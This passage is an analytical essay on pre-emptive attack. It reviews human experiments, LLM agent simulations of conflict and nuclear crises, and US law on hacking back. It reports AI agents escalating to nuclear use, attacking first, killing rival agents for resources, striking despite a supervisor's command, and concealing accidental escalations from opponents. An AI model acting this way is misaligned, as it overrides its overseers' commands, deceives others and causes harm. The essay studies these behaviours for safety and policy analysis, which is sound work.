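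Halevy instead tried to change people's emotions before they played. The share who attacked was almost the same among people he had made afraid (49%), people he had made happy (51%), and the control group (50%), but only 31% of those he had made hopeful attacked. Chipman presents this as a challenge to the idea that fear is the main cause of pre-emptive strikes.

The two findings are compatible. Everyone in Halevy's game already faced a partner who could attack, and a frightening memory gave them no new information about that partner, but removing the partner's ability to attack removes the reason to be afraid. Halevy also warns that his results probably apply better to everyday relationships than to decisions by governments and armed forces, where procedures may outweigh passing emotions. That warning seems relevant to software too, though the effect of what a player expects the other to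 do probably carries over, since an agent can form expectations whether or not it has emotions.

### Do people use an equal right equally?

Two players with identical buttons have an equal right to attack, but one may be more likely to attack or to be harmed. Researchers have looked for such differences by varying who plays against whom.

People attacked members of their own artificial group almost as often as members of another. In the experiments by Simunovic and colleagues, 32% of players attacked a member of another group and 29% attacked a member of their own, a gap that was not statistically significant. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, the researchers grouped people by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the attack rate was 19.3% against both their own group and the other. The rate was 30% among men and about 5% among women.

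Nationality affected how often people attacked in *War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017). In the study, 320 students from the United States, China and Japan each played against one anonymous person from each country, identified only by a national flag. Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked people from their own country. Students who already saw relations between their country and their opponent's as competitive were more likely to attack.

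In a second experiment, Jing and colleagues showed 127 American adults real CNN interviews with experts. A more positive account of US-China economic ties reduced attacks on Chinese players, while a more negative account increased them. The positive account didn't change how often people attacked Japanese players. The researchers concluded that the attacks were still mainly defensive. Participants had the same right to attack everyone, but a reputation unrelated to the individual player made some people more likely to be attacked.

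An AI agent could have the same fault if its training data or instructions described some companies or countries as hostile. It might mistake Alder's backup job for an attack but ignore the same traffic from another firm. Developers could test for this by showing the agent identical traffic under different company names, which is easier than testing every person who holds a weapon.

The number of people on each side also matters. Mifune and colleagues compared individuals with groups of three, who discussed the decision and shared one button. They recorded the choices of 50 individuals or groups for each of the four combinations of attacker and opponent. Groups facing one person attacked about twice as often as attackers in any other combination. A single person facing a group was no more likely to attack than a person facing one other. Mifune and colleagues had predicted that people would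 attack groups more often, because groups seem more threatening.

The larger side was no more able to win, since each side had one button. Mifune and colleagues suggest that the groups may have felt more threatened because a successful attack on them would cost 1,200 yen in total, compared with 400 for the individual. Or the groups may have mistakenly assumed that a lone opponent would be frightened and likely to attack. In that case, they struck first because they thought their opponent feared them, which is the kind of reasoning Schelling described in his example of the householder and the burglar.

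In theory, a large gap in power between rivals can help keep the peace if the stronger side knows it has little to fear, but this fails if the stronger side overestimates how desperate the weaker side is.

### What happens when players can build up weapons

The red button gives both players the same power, but Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, let 228 students build up different amounts. In pairs, the students earned money over 12 rounds by choosing between lotteries that paid between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars. In each round, either student could also spend $1 on a weapon, called a token in the instructions and a rocket in the paper, or $1.50 to strike. A 13th round allowed one last chance to strike.

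A strike succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets than the other player. If both had the same number, the strike disabled both players. If the attacker had fewer, the strike disabled only the attacker. A disabled player lost all earlier lottery earnings, received only 10% of later ones and could never strike again.

Rational players who care only about money should never strike or buy rockets. In the last round a strike costs $1.50 and gains nothing, so players have no reason to fear one or to buy a rocket in the round before. The same argument applies to every earlier round. But if a player expects the other to keep arming, one strike for $1.50 can be cheaper than paying $1 in every round to keep up. Similarly, states in Fearon's account may fight to avoid the cost of an arms race.

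Abbink and colleagues ran four versions of the game.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both start with no rockets and can see each other's | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| The same, but each player's rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and rockets are visible | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| The same head start, but the players can also trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

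In the first version, nobody struck a visibly equal opponent. Twelve pairs stayed equal by buying a rocket in every round. In the other 17, one player fell behind. Nine players struck as soon as they gained an advantage, and another four struck later.

The deterrence view is therefore right about what happened between players who could see that they were equally armed, and whose strikes would have disabled both of them. But keeping the peace cost the 12 pairs $12 per player for rockets they never used, in an experiment where the average person took home $31.50. The peace was also easy to lose, because missing a single purchase usually led to an attack.

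When one player began half a rocket ahead, so that the two could never be equal, the share of pairs with a strike rose from 45% to 70%, though the increase was only borderline statistically significant. Nine of the players with the head start attacked in the first round, before the other player had any rockets.

The side that was stronger at the start carried out 17 of the 21 strikes, so initial relative power mostly decided who won. In the other four pairs, the weaker player overtook the stronger one and then attacked. The stronger players in those pairs had neither attacked nor bought a rocket in the first round. They lost nearly everything as a result, which may be what the other nine were afraid of.

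A larger gap seemed safer. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs in this version were at least one and a half rockets apart, while 15 of the 21 strikes happened when the gap was only half a rocket. That fits the theoretical finding that a small advantage can be more dangerous than a large one. But nine of those 15 strikes happened in the first round, when no pair could have had a larger gap. Some pairs may also have reached a large gap because they were peaceful, rather than the reverse.

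The hidden version had the fewest strikes, with three. All three disabled both players, and one attacker later admitted striking by mistake. In 16 pairs one player gained an advantage without either of them knowing, and none of those pairs fought. Players still bought rockets when they were hidden, spending about $7.60 on average compared with $7.22 in the visible version, but they couldn't tell when it was safe to attack.

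Secrecy might help Alder and Birch in the same way, since neither can easily tell how strong the other's agent is. But the students in this experiment had a particularly good reason to be careful, because striking a stronger opponent automatically disabled the attacker and striking an equal one disabled both. A failed intrusion into Alder's network might do Birch very little harm, especially if Alder couldn't tell who was responsible. Birch could also probe Alder's defences before attacking, which the students couldn't do.

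### Trade and the division of the gains

In the last version, the players could divide $7 in every round if they agreed on the shares. An even split gave each player $3.50, slightly more than the best lottery result. Anyone who struck gave up all future trade. Strikes fell from 70% of pairs to 27%, even though one player still had a head start.

In terms of the earlier models, trade raises the value of lasting peace without weakening either side. Two companies that sell services to each other might therefore have less to fear from equal permission than two that only compete. This would hold only if their agents took those sales into account, which an agent tasked only with protecting a network might not do.

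The stronger side also got almost nothing extra from trading. Among the pairs that never fought, 89% of final demands were for exactly half of the $7. Starting half a rocket ahead made no clear difference, and demands rose by only about 3 cents with each additional rocket. These results are evidence against the strongest form of the relative-power view, in which the side that would win a fight also gets more of any peaceful settlement.

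This evidence is limited, though, because an even split is an obvious choice for two students dividing money that neither had earned, and a strike in this game destroyed the other player's earnings without transferring them. Powell's stronger state can credibly threaten to take territory because it would gain from holding it. A student's threat to spend $1.50 to hurt someone and end their trade was much weaker.

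### From pressing a button to using deadly force

Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent to a wider permission is a change in self-defence law. Many US states have removed the duty to retreat by adopting stand-your-ground laws, which let a person who reasonably fears death or serious injury use deadly force in public even if they could have got away safely. The right formally applies to everyone, and it can cover a fear that was reasonable but mistaken.

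The experiments can't show whether these laws lead to more killings, because the games leave out too much. Answering that question requires homicide records. Being killed is far worse than losing 1,000 yen, so the pre-emptive motive may be much stronger between two armed people. But most people are very reluctant to kill, and someone who does may face arrest and trial. The laws might also deter robbers, who could stay at home for fear of meeting an armed victim, and the games don't include this effect.

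A person who claims self-defence also has to persuade police or a court that the fear was reasonable. If investigators or juries believe some people's fears more readily than others', a law that gives everyone the same right protects those people more.

Unequal treatment of this kind can also make conflict more likely. In the earlier example, lasting peace is worth 10 points, striking first brings 8, and the pre-emptive motive is 3 for each side. An attacker loses 2 points for striking a peaceful rival unless reviewers accept an excuse. The test for unequal rivals multiplies what each side would lose by attacking first and compares the result with the product of their pre-emptive motives, here 3 × 3 = 9.

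| Excuses that reviewers accept | Alder's loss from attacking | Birch's loss from attacking | Product | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of both companies' | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.6 | Yes |
| 90% of Alder's, none of Birch's | 2.2 | 4 | 8.8 | No |

Reviewers accept 45% of excuses on average in both rows. But when they nearly always believe Alder, Alder has less reason to hold back. Birch knows this, so it has more reason to strike first, even though it will certainly be penalized. The numbers are invented, and different ones could leave peace possible in both cases. The example shows that an equal right may need equal enforcement to keep the peace.

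Software agents also differ from the people in these experiments, whose decisions depended on temperament, mood and a guess about a stranger. An agent's response comes from its design, training and instructions, and need not involve fear of death or prison. A penalty on Birch would influence its agent only if Birch changed the agent in response, or if the agent's goals included avoiding penalties for the company.

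Attack rates may be less stable for the same reason. When 50% of students attack, some are cautious and others are trusting. If a thousand companies use the same model with similar instructions, nearly all of their agents might wait, or nearly all might attack, and a single update could move them from one to the other. Developers can find out which by running the agent through the same situation many times before release, as long as it behaves in the test as it would in a real conflict.

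## What do AI agents do when each can attack the other?

Researchers began simulating conflicts between AI agents before the agents could use language. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that briefly removes the other from play. The agents learned by trial and error and fired more often when apples were scarce.

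Most current agents run on large language models, which are trained on human writing, including a great deal about war. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had such models play the leaders of eight countries for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models escalated early and none de-escalated later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, but most of the models produced a few violent or nuclear outliers.

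With eight countries and 27 possible actions, it is hard to tell why a model escalated. A simpler game makes this easier to study.

### Attack or do nothing

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Maxim Chupilkin of the University of Oxford had copies of the same model play each other in 320 games. In each period, every agent chooses to attack or do nothing, without seeing the others' choices. Any attack ends the game, which otherwise stops after 10 periods.

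In the baseline version, two agents play without exchanging messages or knowing how many periods there are. Each of the other versions changes one thing: a third agent joins, the agents learn that there are exactly 10 periods, or they can post public messages. Each model played 20 games of each version. The table shows the share of games that ended in an attack.

| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Sonnet | All four |
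|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Three agents | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
| Known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

Of the 52 baseline games that ended in an attack, 51 ended in the first period, before either agent had done anything to alarm the other. About half of all the baseline agents attacked, a rate similar to that of people in the original red-button experiment. But the AI average combines models that attacked in most games with one, Anthropic's Sonnet, that never attacked. If every company bought the same model, that model's tendency to attack could largely determine whether there was peace.

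Adding a third agent made attacks more common, partly because there was one more possible attacker. Each agent was also more likely to attack, with about 62% doing so compared with 49% in the baseline. In about half of the three-agent games that broke down, all three attacked at once. A new competitor could therefore make Alder and Birch's situation more dangerous even if the rules stayed the same.

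Telling the agents when the game would end had the largest effect. In the tenth and last period, each agent should attack because there is no future peace to protect. If both expect this, they have no reason to keep the peace in the ninth period either, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Some agents wrote out this reasoning, and 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. In Abbink and colleagues' experiment with rockets, the same backward reasoning favors never striking, because a strike cost money and gained nothing. In this game, attacking a peaceful rival brings the best result. An agent that knows when its company will replace it might reason in the same way.

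Allowing public messages reduced attacks, but probably not because of what the agents wrote. Agents could read each other's messages only from the second period, but first-period attacks were already less common, occurring in 33 games with messages and 51 in the baseline. Each version had only one more attack after that. Agents may have waited because they expected to talk, or because the instructions mentioned communication. Chupilkin gives the messages themselves more credit and thinks they helped agents build trust.

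Some messages proposed sensible arrangements. One GPT-5 agent suggested that anyone who wanted to end the peace should first announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND", so that neither side had to fear a surprise. This resembles Schelling's advice to give up the ability to surprise a rival, except that nothing forced the agents to keep the promise. Talking before the first decision might have helped more. If Birch's agent could ask about the backup job before choosing whether to strike, it could act on the answer.

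### Fear or gain?

The game can't show how many agents attacked out of fear, because it also rewards aggression. The instructions rank attacking a peaceful rival as the best outcome, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and, last, doing nothing while the other attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so an agent's only reason not to attack is the prospect of more peaceful periods.

The agents had to explain each choice privately, and their explanations contain both pre-emptive and predatory motives. A GPT-5 agent in the baseline gave a pre-emptive reason, writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Another, in a three-agent game, gave the same reason and also a predatory one, that attacking would bring its best outcome if the others did nothing.

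The models may also have understood the game differently. The instructions rank the outcomes without giving numbers or specifying whether the benefits of peace add up from one period to the next. Attacking immediately is the obvious choice unless they do add up, in which case several periods of peace may be worth more than one successful attack. Sonnet's agents described peace as "an ongoing stream of second-best outcomes", while the GPT-5 agents that attacked often compared the outcomes as if there were only one period. Some of the difference between 0% and 95% may therefore come from how each model interpreted vague instructions rather than how aggressive it is.

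Chupilkin sorted the models' explanations by recurring phrases. In the baseline, 27.9% were precautionary or pre-emptive, and 50.8% were about cooperating because the game might continue. These percentages don't settle the matter, because peaceful games produce more explanations. A game that stays peaceful for 10 periods produces 20, while one that ends immediately produces two. The 28 peaceful baseline games therefore account for about 84% of the explanations, although they were only 35% of the games. Chupilkin also warns that a model's explanation is generated text and may not reveal what caused its choice.

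Researchers could run a better test, modeled on the red-button experiments with people. They could set the payoffs so that an agent loses by attacking a peaceful rival, then compare games in which both agents can attack with games in which only one can. If agents attacked much more often when both could, fear would be the likely reason.

### Deadlines and perceived weakness in a nuclear crisis

Real conflicts usually involve more choices than attacking or doing nothing. Payne (2026, *AI Arms and Influence*) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, but could then act differently.

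At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side escalated to threatening strategic nuclear strikes, such as attacks on major cities. There were only three all-out nuclear attacks, and only one, by Gemini, was deliberate. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

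The table shows how far each model escalated in its 14 games and how many games it won against the other two models.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic threats | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, it reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that not using them meant certain defeat, because it would have no later turn in which to recover. Half of the 12 games with a deadline ended within two turns of it.

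In Chupilkin's game, a known end usually led to an attack in the first period. Attacks in Payne's simulation could come later because the leaders could escalate gradually and the result depended on who held more territory at the deadline. Payne's deadlines also came with different stories, such as an attempt to overthrow the government, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of time and story. Still, an agent that looks safe when it has unlimited time may not be safe when its instructions set a deadline for the attack.

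In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then practised it. Its opponents learned to trust this, so they escalated without much fear of a response. GPT-5.2 lost all four of these games against other models, even though it had 57% of the two sides' combined nuclear power. Payne concludes that superior power is useless if the rival doesn't believe you will use it.

This is only weak evidence against the relative-power view. A side with 57% of the nuclear power had only 39% of the conventional power. More importantly, the simulation awards territory mainly to whichever side escalates further in a turn, so a side that holds back loses ground even if it is stronger. Birch wouldn't necessarily lose ground by holding back. If its agent blocks Alder's traffic and repairs the damage, Alder gains nothing by escalating further.

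The same scoring penalized backing down, which affects what the simulation can show about deterrence. Payne counted 268 actions at the nuclear level, including threats, and found that the opponent de-escalated afterwards only 25% of the time. The penalty may partly explain this low rate, so the rate is weaker evidence against deterrence than it would otherwise be.

The outcome also depended on which models played each other. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats, and their game ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Restraint worked when both sides practised it, as it did for Sonnet's agents in Chupilkin's baseline.

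### False warnings and unadmitted accidents

One of Payne's scenarios comes close to permission to attack on suspicion. In it, a leader reads that the opponent is preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever strikes first will probably survive. In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack in turn 4, reasoning that the time to pre-empt was running out. Claude, playing against Gemini, reasoned that its intelligence reports had significant gaps and that acting on a mistaken warning could start the war it was trying to prevent. It first returned its forces to their original positions, but later escalated and won.

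The same warning can therefore lead one agent to hurry and another to question the evidence. The scenario has no matching version without the warning, so the games don't show how much the warning increased escalation.

Payne also included accidents. Whenever a leader chose an action at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and a set of limited strikes in the other.

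The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none disclosed one. Some planned to benefit from looking reckless. Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and became more suspicious.

This is discouraging for contrition, which means accepting retaliation for one's own mistake, because contrition should work best for this kind of error. Alder and Birch may need to tell their agents explicitly to report mistakes, and may also need a way to verify the reports, since an agent could otherwise call any attack an accident.

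### Can instructions reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter rebuilt Rivera and colleagues' simulation with Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model. They changed the model's instructions and its temperature, which controls how random its output is. They ran each version 10 times and scored each country's actions on a scale from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
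|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Add about 50 words of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

General advice about escalation did little, but asking the model to write down, before acting, how it could de-escalate cut the score by more than half. It also eliminated nuclear actions, though there were only about six of these in the 10 unmodified runs. Escalation still increased over the 14 days, and on the last day the average score was 6.5 with the prompt and 11.1 without it.

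Lowering the temperature may not make every model more peaceful. At a low temperature, a model almost always chooses its most probable action. A model that would otherwise attack 20% of the time may then almost never attack, while one that would otherwise attack 80% of the time may almost always attack. Mistral-7B seems to have been like the first model, but GPT-5 in Chupilkin's game might be like the second.

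Elbaum and Panter argue that their results should reduce alarm about using language models in national security. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals. The second limit matters because an agent that never defends anything would also get a low escalation score.

Every country in the simulation used the modified model. If only Birch made its agent more restrained, Alder's agent might take advantage of that restraint, as GPT-5.2's opponents did. The improvement is therefore better evidence of what two companies could achieve by agreeing to make their agents more restrained than of what one could achieve alone.

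### What happens when the permission changes?

I found no study that lets two AI agents attack each other and varies only what the rules permit, although one may exist. The studies by Chupilkin, Payne, and Elbaum and Panter all left the agents free to attack throughout. Xie and colleagues varied authorisation in *ClashBench* and found a modest effect, but the programs their agents shut down couldn't strike back.

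Some evidence suggests that a ban might not hold. According to Fujimoto and Benz, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in 2025 and found that the agents could launch simulated nuclear strikes despite a supervisor's command not to. This supports the claim by some who stress relative power that an unenforced rule won't stop an agent with a strong enough motive. But it doesn't show how many strikes the command prevented.

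Survival simulations provide more evidence about agents' motives than about the effects of permission. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents next to each other without telling them to survive. Each had 20 units of energy and no way to find more. Every step used at least one unit, and an agent with none left died. An agent could share its energy or kill the other and take the other's energy.

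GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models, including two versions of Claude, never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model. The agents had a clear predatory motive, since killing the other could double the time they had left. They could also have attacked because they feared being killed, and the experiment doesn't separate these motives.

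The agents in that experiment were equally strong. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one of two countries has nuclear weapons, and the model advises that country. It can destroy the other without any risk of retaliation, so it has no pre-emptive motive to launch. The paper has no version in which both countries have nuclear weapons, so it can't show how much fear of attack would increase strike recommendations.

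In the strategy game *Age of LLM* (2026), a player can receive early warning of an enemy nuclear launch only if it can see an enemy launch site at the time. The warning never went off, so the matches didn't show how agents would respond to it. In all 46 matches with a nuclear launch, only the eventual winner launched. The loser didn't know that a weapon was on its way, so permission to retaliate couldn't have helped it.

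The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Two agents could play a game in which each does better by keeping the peace than by attacking a peaceful rival. They would play it under each of the three rules: no force, force permitted after an attack, and force permitted on suspicion. Researchers could vary the agents' relative strength and how often they receive false alarms. They would also need to run the game with and without a penalty for breaking the rules, to find out whether a rule affects agents by itself or only when it is enforced.

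### Do simulated choices predict real ones?

A language model is only a stand-in for a government, and Chupilkin cautions against drawing conclusions about states from his results. Simulations are more directly relevant to Alder and Birch, because the model in the experiment could be the one they install. But the same model can behave very differently when its instructions or surroundings change.

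Calling a simulation a game can change how models behave in it. When Masumori and Ikegami described their simulation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50% to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine chose a move when the same decision was part of an academic game. There is no simple way to correct for this framing, since it reduced attacks by two models but led others to answer a question about violence that they had refused.

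An agent's assigned personality can also affect its choices. Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, tested language models in two standard games and found that the results depended on the agents' assigned personality traits and on whether the agents knew about repeated rounds. If Birch tells its agent to be a relentless defender, a test with neutral instructions may reveal little about how the agent will act.

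A real attack also takes more steps than choosing a word from a list. Birch's agent would have to find a weakness in Alder's systems, get in and shut something down, and it could fail or reconsider at any step. The Gemini instance that entered three real companies' systems during a test stopped on its own. But having to carry out each step doesn't guarantee restraint. The agents in *ClashBench* had working tools and still deliberately interfered with another program in more than half of the runs.

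The direction of an effect is probably a better guide than the exact attack rate. In Chupilkin's experiment, adding a third agent and announcing the end of the game each increased attacks for every model, although the models' starting attack rates ranged from 0% to 95%. It is therefore reasonable to expect similar effects in other models playing this game, but not to conclude that 65% of encounters between real agents would end in an attack.

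Good behaviour in a few trials is also weak evidence of safety. Sonnet's agents never attacked in the 20 baseline games, but if the true chance of an attack were 14% per game, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 games. Birch's agent may face harmless but suspicious traffic every day, so even a much smaller chance of an attack would matter.

Birch could test its own agent in a copy of its network, giving it its real instructions and replaying recorded events such as Alder's backup job. Birch would need about 3,000 runs without a strike to be 95% confident that the agent strikes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases. Payne expects newer versions to replace his models quickly and perhaps behave differently, so Birch would have to repeat the test after each update. Alder's updates could also change the result.

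## Should AI defenders be allowed to strike back at suspected attackers?

In the United States, a company may do almost anything to an intruder inside its own network, but breaking into the intruder's computers is a federal crime. Hacking back means entering or disabling a suspected attacker's computers in response to an intrusion. People have proposed legalising it since about 2013, and the question has become more urgent because AI agents could do it within seconds.

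### From blocking an intruder to hacking back

Suppose Alder's agent really has broken into Birch's network. Birch's agent can block the intruder's connections and cancel the passwords it stole. It can lure the intruder to a decoy server (a honeypot) and record what it does there. It can then isolate the infected machines and delete whatever software Alder's agent left behind. Birch's agent could also go further by tracing the attack to Alder's servers, deleting the stolen files there and shutting the servers down.

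The main US law on striking back is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and intentionally damaging one by sending it code. As a rule of thumb for applying the Act, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) suggest in *Cyber Offense* that a company can generally act within its own network but takes on legal risk once it reaches beyond it. The table follows their analysis.

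| Step | Where it takes effect | Position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic, cancel stolen passwords | Own network | Generally lawful |
| Record the intruder in a honeypot | Own network | Generally lawful |
| Isolate machines, delete the intruder's software | Own network | Generally lawful |
| Plant a file that keeps reporting its location after the intruder steals it | Attacker's computer | May be illegal |
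| Scan the attacker's servers | Attacker's network | May be illegal |
| Retrieve stolen data, flood or disable a server | Attacker's network | Illegal without government authorisation |
| Take over the attacker's web addresses through a court | Internet companies | Lawful with a court order |

Whether an agent may legally act depends on whose computer it affects, not on whether its purpose is defensive. Birch's agent may destroy a copy of Alder's agent running on Birch's server, but it may not touch an identical copy on Alder's server, even while that copy is attacking. So outside a company's own network, the law is stricter than a rule that permits agents to act after an attack.

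An AI agent defending a company's network might not notice when it leaves that network. Raghavan and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over a server inside a company's network. The company's agent treats the server as one more system to examine, follows the attacker into another firm's cloud and acts against computers there. The company can be liable even though no person chose to act outside its network, and the network operator and the software developer could be liable too.

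### What the US government changed in 2026

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House published on 6 March 2026, promises to "unleash the private sector" by giving companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. It also promises to promote AI agents for both defence and disruption.

The strategy doesn't permit companies to hack anyone. A retired US Army lawyer points out on the legal site Mondaq (2026) that a strategy document can't amend a criminal statute. Raghavan and colleagues report that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wasn't asking companies to conduct offensive operations.

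The administration went further on 12 August with a presidential memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). It sets up a programme in which vetted American companies can spy on, disrupt or destroy the computers of foreign criminal groups. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must review every operation, and the company needs written approval before it acts. The officials can't approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that finds it has hit an American system by mistake must stop and report it.

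The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* that hacking outside the programme remains a federal crime. Companies inside it depend on an exemption in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for authorised activity "of a law enforcement agency". ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, notes that the exemption doesn't expressly mention private firms working under federal direction, and that no court has tested whether it covers them. The memorandum gave officials 60 days to write operating procedures. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that payment and legal protection for the companies were still unresolved on 15 October, four days after that deadline.

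Some members of Congress want looser rules. In July 2026, U.S. Senator Mike Lee introduced the *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act*, named after the licences that governments once gave private ships to raid enemy vessels.

| | Ordinary company | August programme | Lee's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom may it strike? | Nobody outside its own network | Foreign criminal groups | Foreign threats on a public list chosen by the president |
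| Who approves? | – | Two officials, for each operation | The president, through a licence |
| What if it harms a bystander? | The victim can sue | No shield against civil claims | No lawsuit over acts the licence expressly authorises |

None of these gives rivals an equal permission. The programme and the bill license American companies to attack foreigners, who get no corresponding right under US law. Other governments could copy them, and if each licenses its own companies to attack across borders, the result will be close to equal permission. An opinion piece, Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilians for defence 16 days after the memorandum, though China is very unlikely to have drafted the revision in response so quickly.

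### Would striking back stop more attacks?

Supporters of a wider permission stress how quickly attackers can move. According to the findings in Lee's bill, thieves can steal, launder and cash out digital money within hours. The FBI has seen attackers using an automated tool go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. But the FBI advises deciding in advance who can act in an emergency and cutting off the attacker's access, and a company can do both without hacking back.

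Roberto Baldoni reaches a similar conclusion in *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), an essay for a foreign policy institute. He thinks a machine-speed attack requires a defence of comparable speed, so governments should authorise agents in advance to block connections, cancel passwords and isolate systems. He would still require a government's approval for entering somebody else's infrastructure. The need for speed is therefore an argument for striking abroad mainly when cutting the connection doesn't stop the damage. The best example is probably stolen money moving through foreign accounts.

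The shortage of police is a separate argument for letting defenders strike back. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* describes American law enforcement as under-resourced and overburdened, which leaves ransomware victims waiting for help. Congress has nevertheless twice declined to pass a bill that would have let victims hack back, because of concerns about attribution (identifying who is responsible), foreign policy and immunity. The August programme responds to the shortage by giving the government more skilled people. It does much less to make responses faster, because two officials must approve each operation in writing.

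Lee also expects private operations to deter attackers. *America Wants to Hack the Planet* (Uren, 2025) is more cautious. Uren thought an earlier bill by Representative David Schweikert wouldn't pass as written, but he liked the idea of allowing private hacking in some circumstances.

Deterrence is difficult if the defender often blames the wrong party. Suppose Alder gains 10 points from an attack on Birch and loses 30 if Birch strikes back. If Birch correctly identifies and strikes Alder after half of its attacks, Alder loses an average of 15 points to counter-strikes per attack, which is more than it gains, so it holds back. But suppose Birch also strikes Alder 20% of the time when Alder has done nothing. Attacking then raises Alder's chance of being hit by only 30 percentage points, an average loss of 9 points, so Alder is better off attacking and does.

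*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models deterrence when a defender can't be sure who attacked. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, who then become more aggressive too. Reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but detecting more attacks whose source is hard to identify can weaken it. An AI system that detects more intrusions may therefore deter fewer of them if it can't tell who is responsible.

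Attackers can also retaliate. During an American operation against a hacking campaign called Flax Typhoon, hackers based in China flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic, and gave up only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. Raghavan and colleagues take this as a warning to companies, which don't have that protection. The incident also gives some support to the view that outcomes depend on relative power, since the attackers stopped once they knew how strong their opponent was. If this is typical, permission to hack back would help a company like Microsoft more than a small one like Birch.

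### Hitting the wrong computer

Attackers rarely work from their own machines. They often attack through computers they have broken into, such as a university's servers or a home computer, or rent space in a cloud where one physical machine serves many customers. Birch's agent may trace an attack to the right computer and still harm a bystander by disabling it.

Identifying the people behind an attack is harder still. Nick Carr, technical director of Microsoft's threat intelligence centre, led its cybercrime and ransomware work for almost four years. He wrote that few organisations can repeatedly get criminal attribution right and that people are regularly wrong about important incidents (cited in Coker, 2026, *President Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*).

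The August memorandum makes it more likely that a company will strike a foreign government by mistake. It requires officials to assume that a foreign group isn't part of a government, or wholly run by one, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Many states use criminals and activists as cover, so what looks like a gang may be an intelligence service. The government that was hit could reasonably regard the strike as an American attack, because the company was acting for the US government.

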